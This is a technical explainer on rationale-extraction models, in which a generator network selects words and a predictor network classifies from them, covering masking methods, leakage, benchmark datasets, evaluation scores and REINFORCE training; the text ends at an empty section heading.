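# Jointly trained generator and predictor models for extracting rationales from text

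## What the models do and why they are trained jointly

Rationale extraction, or selective rationalization, is a way of building text classifiers that show which part of the text produced each prediction. One neural network selects some of the words, another predicts the label from those words alone, and the two learn together from ordinary labelled examples. Researchers have tried it mostly on reviews, news items and medical abstracts, where someone may want to check a prediction without reading the whole document.

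The standard example is a beer review printed in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016). The review is about sixty words long, and its writer gave the beer five stars for look and four for smell. It opens with general remarks, then mentions "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", and ends with the aroma. A model for the look rating should pick the colour phrase and rate the beer from those six words, while a model for the smell rating should pick something from the last sentence.

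The selected words are the rationale. The generator network, which some papers call the selector or explainer, reads the whole review and selects these words. The predictor network, which Lei and colleagues call the encoder, predicts a label from them. A mask z links the two networks. It is a vector with one entry per word, 1 for a selected word and 0 for a hidden one. The model multiplies each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word, by its mask entry, so the predictor receives zeros in place of a hidden word. Some methods allow entries between 0 and 1, and some select whole sentences. The selection rate is the share of the text that the mask leaves visible, here six words out of sixty-one, or about 10%.

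Lei and colleagues require a rationale to be short and sufficient, meaning that the predictor should give nearly the same output from the rationale as from the full text. They use shortness as a proxy for readability, which is hard to write into a training objective, and assume that a short selection is interpretable. The training loss measures sufficiency slightly differently, by comparing the prediction from the rationale with the true rating rather than with the output of a full-text model.

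Neither requirement forces the model to select all of the evidence. The beer reviewer also mentions a brilliant finish and a lack of carbonation, but a model may leave out both if the colour phrase is enough to predict the right score. Yu and colleagues later added a comprehensiveness requirement. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) explains this as meaning that nobody should be able to infer the label from the words left out of the rationale.

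### Learning a selection that nobody has marked

Review sites collect ratings by the million, but reviewers do not underline the words behind each rating. The training data therefore hold texts and labels and no rationales, which makes the mask a latent variable: a quantity that the model needs but the data never show. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, give the model of Lei and colleagues a probabilistic form on this basis. For a text x the generator outputs one probability per word, and the model draws each mask entry as a biased coin flip (a Bernoulli variable) with that probability. The draws together define p(z | x). The predictor defines p(y | x, z), the distribution over labels given the masked text. The probability that the whole model gives to the correct label y is then an average over masks:

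p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over all masks z

Training maximizes a lower bound on the logarithm of this quantity. The bound comes from Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms:

log p(y | x) ≥ E[ log p(y | x, z) ], with z drawn from p(z | x)

The bound favours a generator that puts nearly all its probability on one good mask. Suppose the generator instead gives two masks a probability of one half each, and the predictor gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 from one mask and 0.1 from the other. The left side of the bound is then ln 0.5, or −0.69, and the right side is −1.20. The two sides are equal only when the predictor gives the correct label the same probability from every mask the generator might draw, and concentrating on one mask is the simplest way to approach this. This is useful because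 a finished model shows one rationale per text.

For ratings, Lei and colleagues minimize an expected loss of the same form, with squared error in place of the log-probability. They add penalties for the number of selected words and for breaks between them. Some penalty of this kind is necessary because the bound does not favour short rationales, and a generator that selects every word turns the model into an ordinary classifier, as Bastings and colleagues observe.

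Computing the bound exactly would require running the predictor on every possible mask, and a text of n words has 2ⁿ masks. A beer review of average length, 145 words, has roughly 4 × 10⁴³. Even when a simple generator picks each word independently, the predictor must still be run on every mask, because its output depends on the combination of words. Training therefore uses a few sampled masks per text.

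Sampling the mask makes the generator harder to train. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss to compute how it would change if each parameter changed slightly. This works as usual for the predictor, with the sampled mask as a fixed part of its input, but not for the generator, whose probabilities affect the loss only through a random draw. Suppose the generator gives "ruby" a probability of 0.60 and the draw comes out as 1. With the same random number, a probability of 0.61 also gives 1, so the predictor receives the same words and the loss does not change. The derivative is zero except at the point where the draw flips, where it is undefined, so it cannot be used to improve the generator. Lei and colleagues instead used REINFORCE, which estimates the gradient from the losses of the sampled masks. Bastings and colleagues replaced the binary draws with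 random gates that let gradients through.

The generator and predictor are trained jointly because the rationales are not annotated. Without annotations, the generator has no direct training target, and a low predictor loss is the only sign that it selected useful fragments. The predictor has to learn to make predictions from the fragments the generator selects.

*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) describes another way to break this circle, called FRESH. The method trains a classifier on full texts, uses it to score the importance of each word, extracts a rationale from each text based on those scores, and trains a new predictor on the rationales alone. It needs no sampling, but the selection depends on a different model's scores and never adjusts to the predictor that will use it.

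### What the design guarantees

The design guarantees only that a hidden word cannot reach the predictor directly. This guarantee covers every prediction and, as Jain and colleagues stress, holds however complicated the predictor is. Heat maps of attention weights, a common alternative, offer no comparable guarantee. In a modern language model, the vector at one word's position may carry information from any other word in the text, so a high weight on "ruby" does not establish that "ruby" mattered. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) survey the literature and find that researchers accept a rationale as "faithful" because the selected text was provably the predictor's only input.

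The generator, however, reads the full text, so hidden words can still affect the prediction by affecting which words it selects. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) constructs an extreme case for positive and negative reviews. An opaque classifier reads the full text and chooses the label. The generator then selects the first word of the review if the label is positive and the first two words if it is negative, and the predictor learns to translate one word into "positive" and two into "negative". The model is as accurate as the opaque classifier, and the predictor still sees only the selected words, as guaranteed, but the rationale doesn't explain why the classifier chose the label. In a version that is harder to detect, the generator selects the three most positive or most negative words in the text, depending on the label already chosen,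 and a human reader would find those rationales reasonable.

It is harder to establish whether trained models do this. Jacovi and Goldberg tried to predict the decisions of several rationale models from the mask, without seeing any of the words. For the model of Lei and colleagues, their classifier scored 69% on IMDB film reviews, where guessing gives 50%, and 41% on AgNews, where guessing among four topics gives 25%. It scored lower for FRESH, at 54% and 35%. Jacovi and Goldberg concede that the test does not prove that the predictor uses the pattern. Some of the signal may also have a harmless explanation, for instance if complaints take more words than praise. But the mask does contain information about the decision, and nothing in the training objective keeps the predictor from using it.

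A rationale can also mislead even when the mask does not encode the label. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a review that praises a film about the history of Iran but expresses disappointment that it is so short. The generator might determine the label from "Iran" but select only "disappointed", because the predictor gives the intended label whenever the generator selects that word. The predictor does use this rationale, but the rationale omits the evidence that determined the label.

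A rationale does not show why the generator selected it. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH does not readily explain why it selected one rationale over another. People cannot work out the reason by watching the model's selections either. Zheng and colleagues replaced single words in film-review sentences with near-synonyms and kept the cases where the predicted label did not change. In these cases, the selection changed 34% of the time for a model with continuous gates and 23% of the time for one trained with Lei and colleagues' method. With the continuous gates, over 70% of the changes fell on words other than the replaced word. Zheng and colleagues then showed ten of a model's real decisions to graduate students with machine-learning knowledge and asked them to match selections to sentences before and after a swap. The students matched 45 of 80 pairs correctly, about as many as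 expected from guessing.

Methods that explain an already trained classifier estimate which words mattered to a prediction, and the estimate can be wrong. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model around a single prediction. A rationale model restricts the text its predictor sees, so it is clear which words the predictor used. But this restriction also changes the classifier and may make it less accurate.

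### Where the idea came from

Lei and colleagues introduced the two-part neural model in 2016, but earlier work had already used labels to guide the selection of text. In *A Joint Model of Text and Aspect Ratings for Sentiment Summarization*, Titov and McDonald (2008) wanted to summarize what hotel guests think of service, location and rooms. Their reviews had a rating for each aspect but no annotations on the text. They combined a topic model, which sorts words into themes, with one rating classifier per aspect. In the simplest version, only words sorted under "rooms" could help predict the rooms rating.

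That version had a flaw, because the ratings are correlated. All three ratings were equal in 5,250 of the 10,000 reviews, and a complaint about dirty rooms also predicts a poor rating for service. Titov and McDonald therefore added a score computed from all the words in the review, so their final model does not strictly mask the text. They trained it by Gibbs sampling, which redraws the topic of one word at a time given the topics of all the others.

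Lei and colleagues gave the predictor only the selected text, used neural networks for both the generator and the predictor, and changed the aim from summarizing opinions to justifying predictions. Correlated ratings were a problem for them too. Ratings for different aspects of a beer correlate at 63.5% on average, so they had to train on subsets of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews chosen to weaken that correlation.

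*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) credits them with the first such two-player game for text. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) still uses their layout, training a generator and a predictor on a prediction loss plus a loss that pushes the rationale's length towards a target.

### The usual datasets and measures

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of datasets. The beer reviews come from the website BeerAdvocate. McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012), in *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*, gathered 1,586,259 of them, each with ratings for feel, look, smell, taste and the beer overall. They also had every sentence in 1,000 of the reviews labeled with the aspect it discusses. Crowd workers' labels matched the researchers' own only about 30% of the time. McAuley and colleagues then hired two people who knew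 beer, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with each other (a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance). Nearly all of the 1,000 labeled reviews serve as the test set for rationales.

Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, add Hotels (hotel reviews), IMDB, AgNews and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST. ERASER, a benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues, brings together tasks for which people have marked the evidence in the text. Jain and colleagues use three of its tasks, Evidence Inference, Movies and MultiRC, alongside SST and AgNews, and give these figures:

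| Dataset | What the model predicts | Texts | Average length (tokens) | Share marked by annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | sentiment of a sentence | 9,613 | 17 | no marks |
| AgNews | topic of a news item | 127,600 | 30 | no marks |
| Evidence Inference | result reported in a clinical-trial abstract | 7,193 | 349 | 10% |
| Movies | sentiment of a film review | 1,999 | 728 | 31% |
| MultiRC | whether an answer about a passage is true | 32,091 | 297 | 18% |

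On SST, Bastings and colleagues predict five grades of sentiment, and their full-text baseline, a classifier that reads the whole text, gets 47% right. Jain and colleagues predict two grades with a stronger language model and report a full-text score of 0.90. Comparing a rationale model from one paper with a baseline from the other would therefore be meaningless.

On BeerAdvocate, the models predict numerical ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and are usually evaluated by mean squared error. The best full-text network of Lei and colleagues has an error of 0.0087, or a typical miss of about half a star on the original five-star scale.

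A rationale's precision is the share of its words that lie inside the text annotators marked. Lei and colleagues' best generator reached 96.3% precision for appearance while selecting 14% of the words. BeerAdvocate's annotations cover whole sentences, so "a" or "with" in a marked sentence counts as much as "ruby". Precision also doesn't measure how much marked text the model left out, so a model that selected just one marked word per review would score 100%.

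Token F1 corrects this by taking the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of marked words that the model selected. But it has the opposite bias when whole sentences are marked. If the model selects only the six-word colour phrase from a marked sentence of twenty-two words, its precision is perfect but its recall is 27%, so its F1 is only 0.43. Both scores are hard to interpret without the selection rate.

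Both scores measure plausibility, which is how well a rationale matches what people would have chosen. *UNIREX* (2021) treats plausibility and faithfulness, which is how accurately the rationale reflects the model's own reasoning, as separate requirements. Zheng and colleagues' disguised model, which makes three strongly worded picks for a label that is already decided, could score well on both precision and accuracy.

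## Designing the generator, the mask and the predictor

Before training, the designer must decide what the generator selects, whether its choices depend on each other, how the model hides the rest of the text, and which networks read the text. Most of these decisions trade the readability of the rationale against ease of training. Hiding the unselected text requires more care, because even a small mistake lets hidden words reach the predictor, which breaks the design's only guarantee, that the predictor uses only the selected text.

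### Words or sentences

The models of Lei et al. and Bastings et al. select single words, but the model in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (Paranjape, Joshi et al., 2020) selects whole sentences. Its generator runs a pretrained transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, over the text. For each sentence, it joins the vectors of the first and last tokens and computes a selection probability from the result. At test time, it keeps a fixed share of the sentences, choosing those with the highest probabilities.

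Selecting whole sentences rather than individual words makes the search far smaller. Paranjape and colleagues cap a beer review at ten sentences, which leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible masks, whereas masking individual words in an average review allows about 4 × 10⁴³. With their budget of 20%, the trained model picks two sentences out of ten, and there are 45 such pairs.

A whole sentence is also easier to read. It keeps a negation next to the word it negates, while a word-level generator can return scattered fragments unless a penalty discourages them. *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example, in which a model of Lei and colleagues' type correctly classified a beer's aroma as negative but selected only a hyphen as its rationale.

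Sentence selection is useless when the text is only one sentence long, as in SST. Informal writers also run several topics together in one sentence. One beer review has no full stop between "the head was gone" and "s - stale cereal grains dominate", so any sentence-level rationale for the smell includes a remark about the foam.

It is unclear whether selecting words or selecting sentences finds the annotated text more reliably. BeerAdvocate's sentence-level annotations should favour sentence selection. In *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) quote sentence-level scores for Lei and colleagues' design and for A2R, a later variant with a second predictor that reads softly masked text. The same group also trained both designs at word level. The table gives token F1 in percent.

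| Design | Unit | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | one sentence | 72.8 | 65.9 | 51.0 |
| Lei and colleagues | words | 72.3 | 58.1 | 65.5 |
| A2R | one sentence | 72.9 | 70.0 | 58.0 |
| A2R | words | 72.5 | 63.2 | 57.4 |

Selecting sentences works clearly better than selecting words on aroma and about equally well on appearance. On palate, the original design does much better with words. A2R's developers reported the sentence-level figures and Liu and colleagues reported the word-level figures, so the rows differ in more than the unit selected.

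Paranjape and colleagues also trained a word-level version of their model. Its F1 for predicting sentiment in film reviews was 93.5, compared with 84.0 for the sentence-level version. On MultiRC, its F1 was 65.6, compared with 62.1. But the word-level version had an additional recurrent network, which may account for some of the gain.

Pretrained transformers split rare words into pieces, so the generator should make one decision per word and copy it to all of that word's pieces. Otherwise the rationale may contain only part of a word.

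### Independent or linked choices

The simplest generator decides on each word separately. Lei and colleagues run a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and carries a state forward, over the text in both directions. The resulting vector hₜ for word t reflects the words on either side of it, and the selection probability depends on that vector:

p(zₜ = 1 | x) = σ(W·hₜ + b)

Here W and b are learned weights, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probability of a whole mask is the product over its entries:

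p(z | x) = Π p(zₜ | x), over all words t

The choices are independent only when conditioned on the text. "Ruby" can get a high probability because "red-amber" follows it, but the draw for "red-amber" cannot depend on whether "ruby" was selected.

A recurrent generator removes this restriction. It goes through the text from left to right and conditions each choice on the earlier ones:

p(z | x) = Π p(zₜ | x, z₁, …, zₜ₋₁), over all words t

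A second, smaller recurrent network summarizes the words and choices so far in a running state, which is an extra input to the formula for the next probability. Bastings and colleagues add the same kind of network for beer reviews.

The difference between independent and recurrent generators matters when either of two passages would be enough. Suppose the model should show either the colour phrase or "brilliant finish", but not both. An independent generator that gives each phrase a probability of one half shows both a quarter of the time and neither a quarter of the time. A recurrent generator can pick the first phrase half the time and pick the second exactly when it skipped the first.

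In Lei and colleagues' experiments, this flexibility improved results only slightly. On the smell aspect, the recurrent generator learned in fewer passes over the data, but the two versions reached similar precision. Final precision was 96.3% for the recurrent generator and 94.8% for the independent one on appearance, 95.1% and 93.8% on smell, and 80.2% and 79.3% on palate. Lei and colleagues also used rationales to find similar questions on the AskUbuntu forum. With roughly a tenth of each question selected, the recurrent version scored 54.6 in mean average precision, a measure of ranking quality, and the independent version scored 53.6.

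A likely reason for the small gap between independent and recurrent selection is that training favours a single mask per text, and independent probabilities close to 0 and 1 can express any single mask. Recurrent selection is also slow on long texts because it draws its choices one after another. It complicates the length penalty too, since the exact formulas that Bastings and colleagues derive for expected penalties assume independent choices. Independent selection is therefore the better starting point, and both Paranjape and colleagues and the FR model use it.

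### Four ways to hide a word

**Zeroing**, the basic method, multiplies each word's embedding by its mask entry. A recurrent predictor still takes a step for every hidden word, with a vector of zeros as input. Zeroing also suits training methods with fractional masks, since an embedding can be multiplied by an entry such as 0.3.

**Deletion** removes the hidden words and joins the remaining ones. This fits Lei and colleagues' definition of the generator's output as a shorter sequence of words, and it shortens the predictor's input. But deletion can't apply a fractional mask value such as 0.3, and it puts words side by side that were separated in the original text. If the generator selects "not" and "good" from "not cheap but good", the predictor receives "not good".

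**Substitution** replaces every hidden word's embedding with the same fixed vector. With BERT, a pretrained transformer, the natural choice is the vector of the mask token, because BERT was pretrained to predict words hidden behind that token. The match is imperfect because pretraining hid about 15% of the tokens at a time, whereas a rationale model often hides 80% or 90%. A fractional mask entry z can blend the word's embedding e with the mask token's vector m as z·e + (1 − z)·m.

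**Blocking attention** works only in transformers. Each transformer layer updates the vector at each position using several weighted averages over all positions, computed in parallel by separate heads. Blocking sets the weight of every hidden position to zero. Paranjape and colleagues do this in every head of every layer of the predictor.

### Masking too late

None of these methods works if the model applies the mask to vectors already encoded from the full text. An encoder, whether recurrent or a transformer, mixes each word's vector with information from its neighbours. Running one encoder over the full text and giving the predictor only the vectors the generator chooses saves a second pass, but those vectors already contain information from hidden words.

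Suppose a model represents each word in the texts "not so good" and "oh so good" by a single number: −4 for "not", 0 for "oh" and "so", and 1 for "good". The encoder replaces each number with the average of the three numbers in its text. The generator selects only "good" in both texts. The predictor adds up the numbers it receives and outputs "positive" if the sum is above zero.

| Order of steps | "not so good" | "oh so good" |
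|---|---|---|
| Mask, then encode | (0, 0, 1) → (⅓, ⅓, ⅓): positive | (0, 0, 1) → (⅓, ⅓, ⅓): positive |
| Encode, then mask | (−1, −1, −1) → (0, 0, −1): negative | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) → (0, 0, ⅓): positive |

The predictor receives the same input from both texts when the mask comes first. When the mask comes last, a supposedly hidden word alone causes the model to give the texts opposite labels, even though it displays "good" as the rationale for both.

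For the same reason, blocking attention only in a transformer's last layer is not enough. If the first layer is unblocked, the vector at "good" already contains information about "not", and blocking later layers cannot remove it. The description by Paranjape and colleagues is easy to misread on this point because their formula for the rationale multiplies the mask by sentence vectors that a transformer has already mixed with their context. That step alone would let information from hidden sentences through, and only the blocking in every layer of the predictor keeps it out.

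Full blocking stops a hidden word from affecting the vectors at other positions, but the network still computes a vector at the hidden position, and that vector encodes the word. A predictor that averages over all positions would therefore use hidden words. Paranjape and colleagues avoid this by reading the prediction from a special classification token. Averaging over only the selected positions would also work.

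*Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (Santos, Niculae and colleagues, 2024) uses a pooling layer to combine the vectors of the selected words into a single vector, and predicts from that vector instead of a masked sequence. This is safe if the pooled vectors are plain word embeddings, but it leaks information about the unselected words if an encoder has already mixed the vectors. The paper describes the inputs as word embeddings but also sets the layer's size to match "the encoder vectors", so anyone reusing the design should check in the code which vectors enter the layer. A perturbation test, which changes the unselected words while keeping the mask fixed, exposes such leaks.

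### What a correct mask lets through

A correct mask still passes on more than the selected words themselves:

| Way of hiding | What else reaches the predictor |
|---|---|
| Zeroing or substitution | length of the text, number and positions of the selected words |
| Blocking attention | number and positions of the selected words |
| Deletion | number of the selected words |

In *FR*, Liu and colleagues tested whether joint training exploits such information. They first trained a generator to signal a beer's palate rating by whether it selected the first token of the review, and stopped when this signal matched the label in 71% of cases. They then trained this generator in the usual way with a new predictor. The resulting model got 84% of the labels right, but its token F1 was only 10.8, compared with 65.5 for a model trained without the first step. Joint training didn't remove the signal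 because the predictor could use it to predict the label, which left little pressure on the generator to select real evidence.

The lone hyphen can also work as a code if the generator selects one only when the review is negative. No way of hiding text prevents the generator from encoding the label in its selection. Deleting the unselected words hides the positions of the selected ones, and fixing the number of selected words makes the count uninformative, but the choice of words can still reveal the label, as in Zheng and colleagues' disguised model.

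### Leaving the question visible

Some tasks pair the passage with a question, as in MultiRC, or with a claim that the passage supports or refutes, as in FEVER. The label depends on the question or claim, so Paranjape and colleagues always leave it visible and let the generator choose only among the sentences of the passage. The selection rate then measures how much of the passage the model needed.

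Their model encodes the question and the passage as one sequence, so the mask must also stop the question's words from attending to hidden sentences. Otherwise, those words would carry the content of the hidden sentences to the predictor.

Letting the predictor see the question also allows shortcuts. The predictor may learn to guess the label from the wording of the question alone, which a builder can measure by running the predictor with an empty rationale. It may also rely on matching words. In one FEVER example, the claim is "Unforced labor is a reason for human trafficking", and the passage mentions forced labour. The model wrongly predicted that the passage supports the claim, and Paranjape and colleagues suspect that it treated "forced" and "unforced" as the same word.

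### One encoder or two

Lei and colleagues and Bastings and colleagues give the generator and the predictor separate encoders. Folded rationalization (FR) uses one encoder for both. A GRU, a type of recurrent network, reads the full text in both directions, and a small output layer turns each word's vector into a selection probability. The model then multiplies the original word embeddings by the mask and runs the result through the same GRU. A second output layer predicts the label from this second pass. The second pass is necessary because the vectors from the first carry information about the words the mask removes.

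Liu and colleagues use one encoder for both the generator and the predictor because they found that the predictor learns faster than the generator. The predictor can then overfit to the poor fragments that an untrained generator selects. With separate encoders, they got the best rationales when the predictor's learning rate was about a fifth of the generator's. Sharing the encoder removes most of the need to balance the two learning rates.

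They also offer a proof that a perfectly trained FR model gives the same output for every rationale made up only of uninformative words, which would mean that a hyphen could not signal the label. A word is uninformative if adding it to any part of the text leaves the label probabilities unchanged. They argue that adding such a word leaves the prediction unchanged, so the mask over the other words and the encoder's vectors must also stay the same. Neither conclusion follows, because different masks can produce the same prediction, and an output layer that turns 200 numbers into one probability gives the same result for many different vectors.

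The experiments are better evidence. The table compares separate encoders with a shared one on three beer aspects and three hotel aspects, at similar selection rates.

| Aspect | Accuracy, separate | Accuracy, shared | Token F1, separate | Token F1, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 84.0 | 87.2 | 72.3 | 82.8 |
| Beer: aroma | 85.2 | 88.6 | 58.1 | 73.4 |
| Beer: palate | 90.0 | 89.7 | 65.5 | 67.0 |
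| Hotel: location | 97.5 | 93.5 | 47.1 | 57.1 |
| Hotel: service | 97.5 | 94.5 | 33.5 | 44.8 |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 96.0 | 96.0 | 31.6 | 38.7 |

Sharing an encoder between the generator and the predictor raises token F1 on all six aspects, though only slightly on palate. Accuracy drops by four points on hotel location and three on service, although Liu and colleagues argue that sharing does not reduce it. In the experiment with the first-token signal, the shared model kept a token F1 of 58.1, while the model with separate encoders fell to 10.8. When the signal matched the label in about 75% of cases, the shared model's score fell to 51.0, so sharing weakens the effect of such signals but does not eliminate it.

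Sharing does not increase model size and is easy to try on the basic design. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may work less well in designs with additional modules, because the relations between the parts become more complicated.

### Recurrent or pretrained encoders

Many of the published comparisons use small recurrent encoders. Lei and colleagues chose a type called RCNN, with 323,000 parameters. An LSTM, the more common recurrent network, had twice as many parameters but was slightly less accurate at classifying beer reviews from their full text. Bastings and colleagues found that the two performed about equally well.

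BERT's base version has about 110 million parameters and usually makes a stronger classifier, but it can process at most 512 tokens at a time. The documents in BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, average 3,300 tokens, and the full articles in Evidence Inference average 4,600. Paranjape and colleagues therefore kept only the passage whose vocabulary best matched the question. In Evidence Inference, 51.8% of these passages contained evidence that annotators had marked, so in nearly half the cases the generator could not select it.

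Pretrained encoders can also produce much worse rationales. In 2023 tests by Liu and colleagues, Lei and colleagues' design with BERT got 92.1% of the appearance labels right, but its token F1 was 20.5. With GRUs, Liu's group had measured 84.0% accuracy and a token F1 of 72.3. The BERT model's precision was 22.1%, only slightly better than random selection, which would have reached roughly 18%, the share of words annotators marked for this aspect. Liu and colleagues suspect that a powerful encoder detects very small irregularities in the selection.

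This outcome depends on more than the encoder. In the same paper, Liu and colleagues propose a design that adds a classifier trained on full texts to check the rationales, and it reached 72.8 with BERT. Paranjape and colleagues' original sentence-level model, also built on BERT, scored 53.1 for appearance, while Liu and colleagues quote a score of 20.5 for a re-implementation of that method. A small recurrent model is the safer first build because it trains quickly and has more published scores to compare against.

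## Training the generator by sampling with REINFORCE

REINFORCE trains the generator by trial and error. The generator draws a random mask, the predictor makes a prediction from it, and the update shifts probability from masks with a high loss to those with a low one. The update needs only the value of the loss, so it works even though the derivative through a random draw is zero. However, the gradient is very noisy. According to *MIL-BERT* (2026), researchers relied on REINFORCE for these models until the Gumbel-softmax, a differentiable stand-in for the random draw, became popular. *Learn from A Rationalist*, for example, uses it. REINFORCE still has the advantages of a gradient that is correct on average and training masks that are strictly binary.

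### Gradients for the two networks

For a text x with label y, let cost(z) be the squared error of the prediction from mask z plus the penalties for selecting many or scattered words. Training minimizes the expected cost:

J = Σ p(z | x) · cost(z), summed over all masks z

The generator's parameters θ affect only the probabilities p(z | x), because the cost of a mask does not depend on how likely the generator was to draw it. The derivative is therefore

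∂J/∂θ = Σ cost(z) · ∂p(z | x)/∂θ

A text has far too many masks to compute this sum, and the sum is not an average, so drawing masks from the generator cannot estimate it directly. But the derivative of log p equals the derivative of p divided by p, so p · ∂log p/∂θ can take the place of ∂p/∂θ:

∂J/∂θ = Σ p(z | x) · cost(z) · ∂log p(z | x)/∂θ = E[ cost(z) · ∂log p(z | x)/∂θ ]

The gradient is now an average over masks drawn from the generator. A single sampled mask gives an unbiased estimate of it, meaning that over many draws the estimates average to the exact gradient.

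The predictor's parameters φ affect the cost but not the probabilities, so their gradient is simpler:

∂J/∂φ = E[ ∂cost(z)/∂φ ]

This is ordinary backpropagation with the sampled mask as a fixed part of the input. Lei and colleagues call the whole procedure a "doubly stochastic gradient" because training samples both the texts and the masks.

When the generator selects each word independently, log p(z | x) is a sum over words. Let aₜ be the logit of word t, the number that σ turns into the selection probability pₜ. Then

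∂log p(z | x)/∂aₜ = zₜ − pₜ

The gradient estimate for each logit is the cost multiplied by 1 − pₜ if the generator selected the word and by −pₜ if it did not. Backpropagation uses these values to compute gradients for the generator's weights. A recurrent generator uses the same formula, but its pₜ depends on the earlier draws.

The estimate doesn't require a derivative of the cost with respect to the mask, so, as the survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) points out, the method works with any cost that one can evaluate. In a rationale model, the predictor can delete the hidden words instead of zeroing them. Lei and colleagues suggest that the predictor could even be a boosting classifier, which combines many simple classifiers, rather than a neural network.

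### A two-word example

In this constructed example, a text consists of the words "the" and "delicious", and the generator selects each with probability 0.5. The predicted rating is off by 0.2 if the generator selects "delicious" and by 0.5 if it doesn't, so the squared error is 0.04 or 0.25. Each selected word adds a penalty of 0.05. The table shows the gradient estimates for the logit of "delicious".

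| Mask drawn | Cost | Estimate | Estimate after subtracting the mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither word | 0.25 | −0.125 | −0.0275 |
| "the" only | 0.30 | −0.15 | −0.0525 |
| "delicious" only | 0.09 | +0.045 | −0.0525 |
| both words | 0.14 | +0.07 | −0.0275 |
| Average | 0.195 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.098 | 0.0125 |

The exact gradient is also −0.16 × 0.25 = −0.04. Selecting "delicious" changes the average cost by −0.16, from 0.275 to 0.115, and the selection probability changes by 0.25 per unit of the logit when the probability is 0.5. Training moves against the gradient, so a negative gradient correctly raises the logit.

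However, two of the four estimates are positive, so they lower it. All the costs are positive, so each update makes the mask the generator has just drawn less likely, however good it was. The generator still learns on average, because masks without "delicious" have higher costs and therefore produce larger updates.

Subtracting the mean cost of 0.195 solves the problem in this example. Masks with below-average cost now become more likely, and all four estimates have the right sign. The average estimate stays at −0.04, while the standard deviation falls to about an eighth of its previous value. One corrected estimate is therefore as precise as the average of about 62 uncorrected ones.

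### The training loop

1. Take a batch of texts with their labels.
2. Run the generator over each full text to get a selection probability for every word.
3. Draw one or more masks per text from these probabilities.
4. Hide the unselected words and run the predictor on the rest.
5. Compute the cost of each mask, which is the prediction loss plus the penalties.
6. Subtract a baseline, such as a running average of past costs, and treat the result as a fixed number.
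7. Multiply this number by the gradient of log p(z | x) to get the generator's gradient. Backpropagate the prediction loss to get the predictor's gradient.
8. Average the gradients over the masks and the batch, then update both networks and the baseline.

In most software, a single loss produces both gradients:

loss = cost(z) + [cost(z) − b] · log p(z | x)

Here b is the baseline, and the software must treat the square bracket as a constant. If gradients flow through the bracket, the predictor's gradient is multiplied by 1 + log p(z | x). For a 145-word review with every probability at 0.5, log p(z | x) is about −100, so the multiplier is about −99 and training would increase the predictor's errors.

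Bastings and colleagues reimplemented the beer model of Lei and colleagues, and their settings are a reasonable starting point. They used batches of 256 reviews, 200 hidden units and the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.0004. They trained for 100 passes over the data and kept the version with the lowest validation loss.

After training, the generator no longer needs to sample. Guerreiro and Martins note that most rationale models select words deterministically at test time. The simplest rule is to keep every word whose selection probability is above 0.5.

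### Why long texts are harder

Even with the mean subtracted, REINFORCE gives unreliable gradient estimates for the other word in the example, "the". Selecting "the" only adds a penalty, so the gradient for its logit is +0.0125, and training should lower the logit. But if the generator draws both words, the cost is 0.14, which is below average because of "delicious", and the update makes both words more likely. The corrected estimates for "the" have the wrong sign for two of the four masks, and their standard deviation is 0.04, more than three times the gradient.

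This happens because a single number, the cost of the whole mask, is the feedback for every word's selection. *Learning Hard Alignments with Variational Inference* (2017) describes the same difficulty in models that make a sequence of discrete choices. A shared signal rewards or punishes all the choices together, which can increase the variance. There is no obvious way to divide the prediction loss among the selected words, because the predictor reads them in combination.

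Now suppose that the text contains 143 more words like "the", each adding 0.05 to the cost when selected. The text is then 145 words long, about the length of an average beer review. The gradient for "delicious" is still −0.04, but the standard deviation of its estimates grows:

| | 2 words | 145 words |
|---|---|---|
| Cost used as it is | 0.098 | 1.89 |
| Mean cost subtracted | 0.0125 | 0.15 |

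Averaging over N masks divides the standard deviation by √N. Reducing it to 0.04, the size of the gradient, would take about 14 masks with the mean subtracted and more than 2,200 without.

In this example, the variance of the uncorrected estimate eventually grows with the square of the text length, because the average cost grows too. If the mean cost is subtracted, the variance grows in proportion to the length. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* also gives quadratic growth for a cost that is a sum of many terms, and notes that terms unrelated to a parameter still add noise to its gradient. The penalties in the example are unrealistically large. Lei and colleagues used penalties of between 0.0002 and 0.0004 per word, so most of the noise in their model must come from how other words affect the prediction.

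Long texts also have more masks to explore. Jain and colleagues name the large number of possible rationales as a likely source of high variance. *Discrete Variational Autoencoders* (2016) points out that REINFORCE with any D hidden variables needs at least D samples to capture how the loss varies in every direction, which would mean at least 145 masks per update for a 145-word review.

Training can work with far fewer samples because the generator uses the same weights for every review. What it learns about "delicious" in one review carries over to others, and much of the sampling noise averages out over thousands of reviews. Selecting whole sentences instead of individual words also helps, since a ten-sentence review requires only ten choices.

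### Baselines and multiple masks

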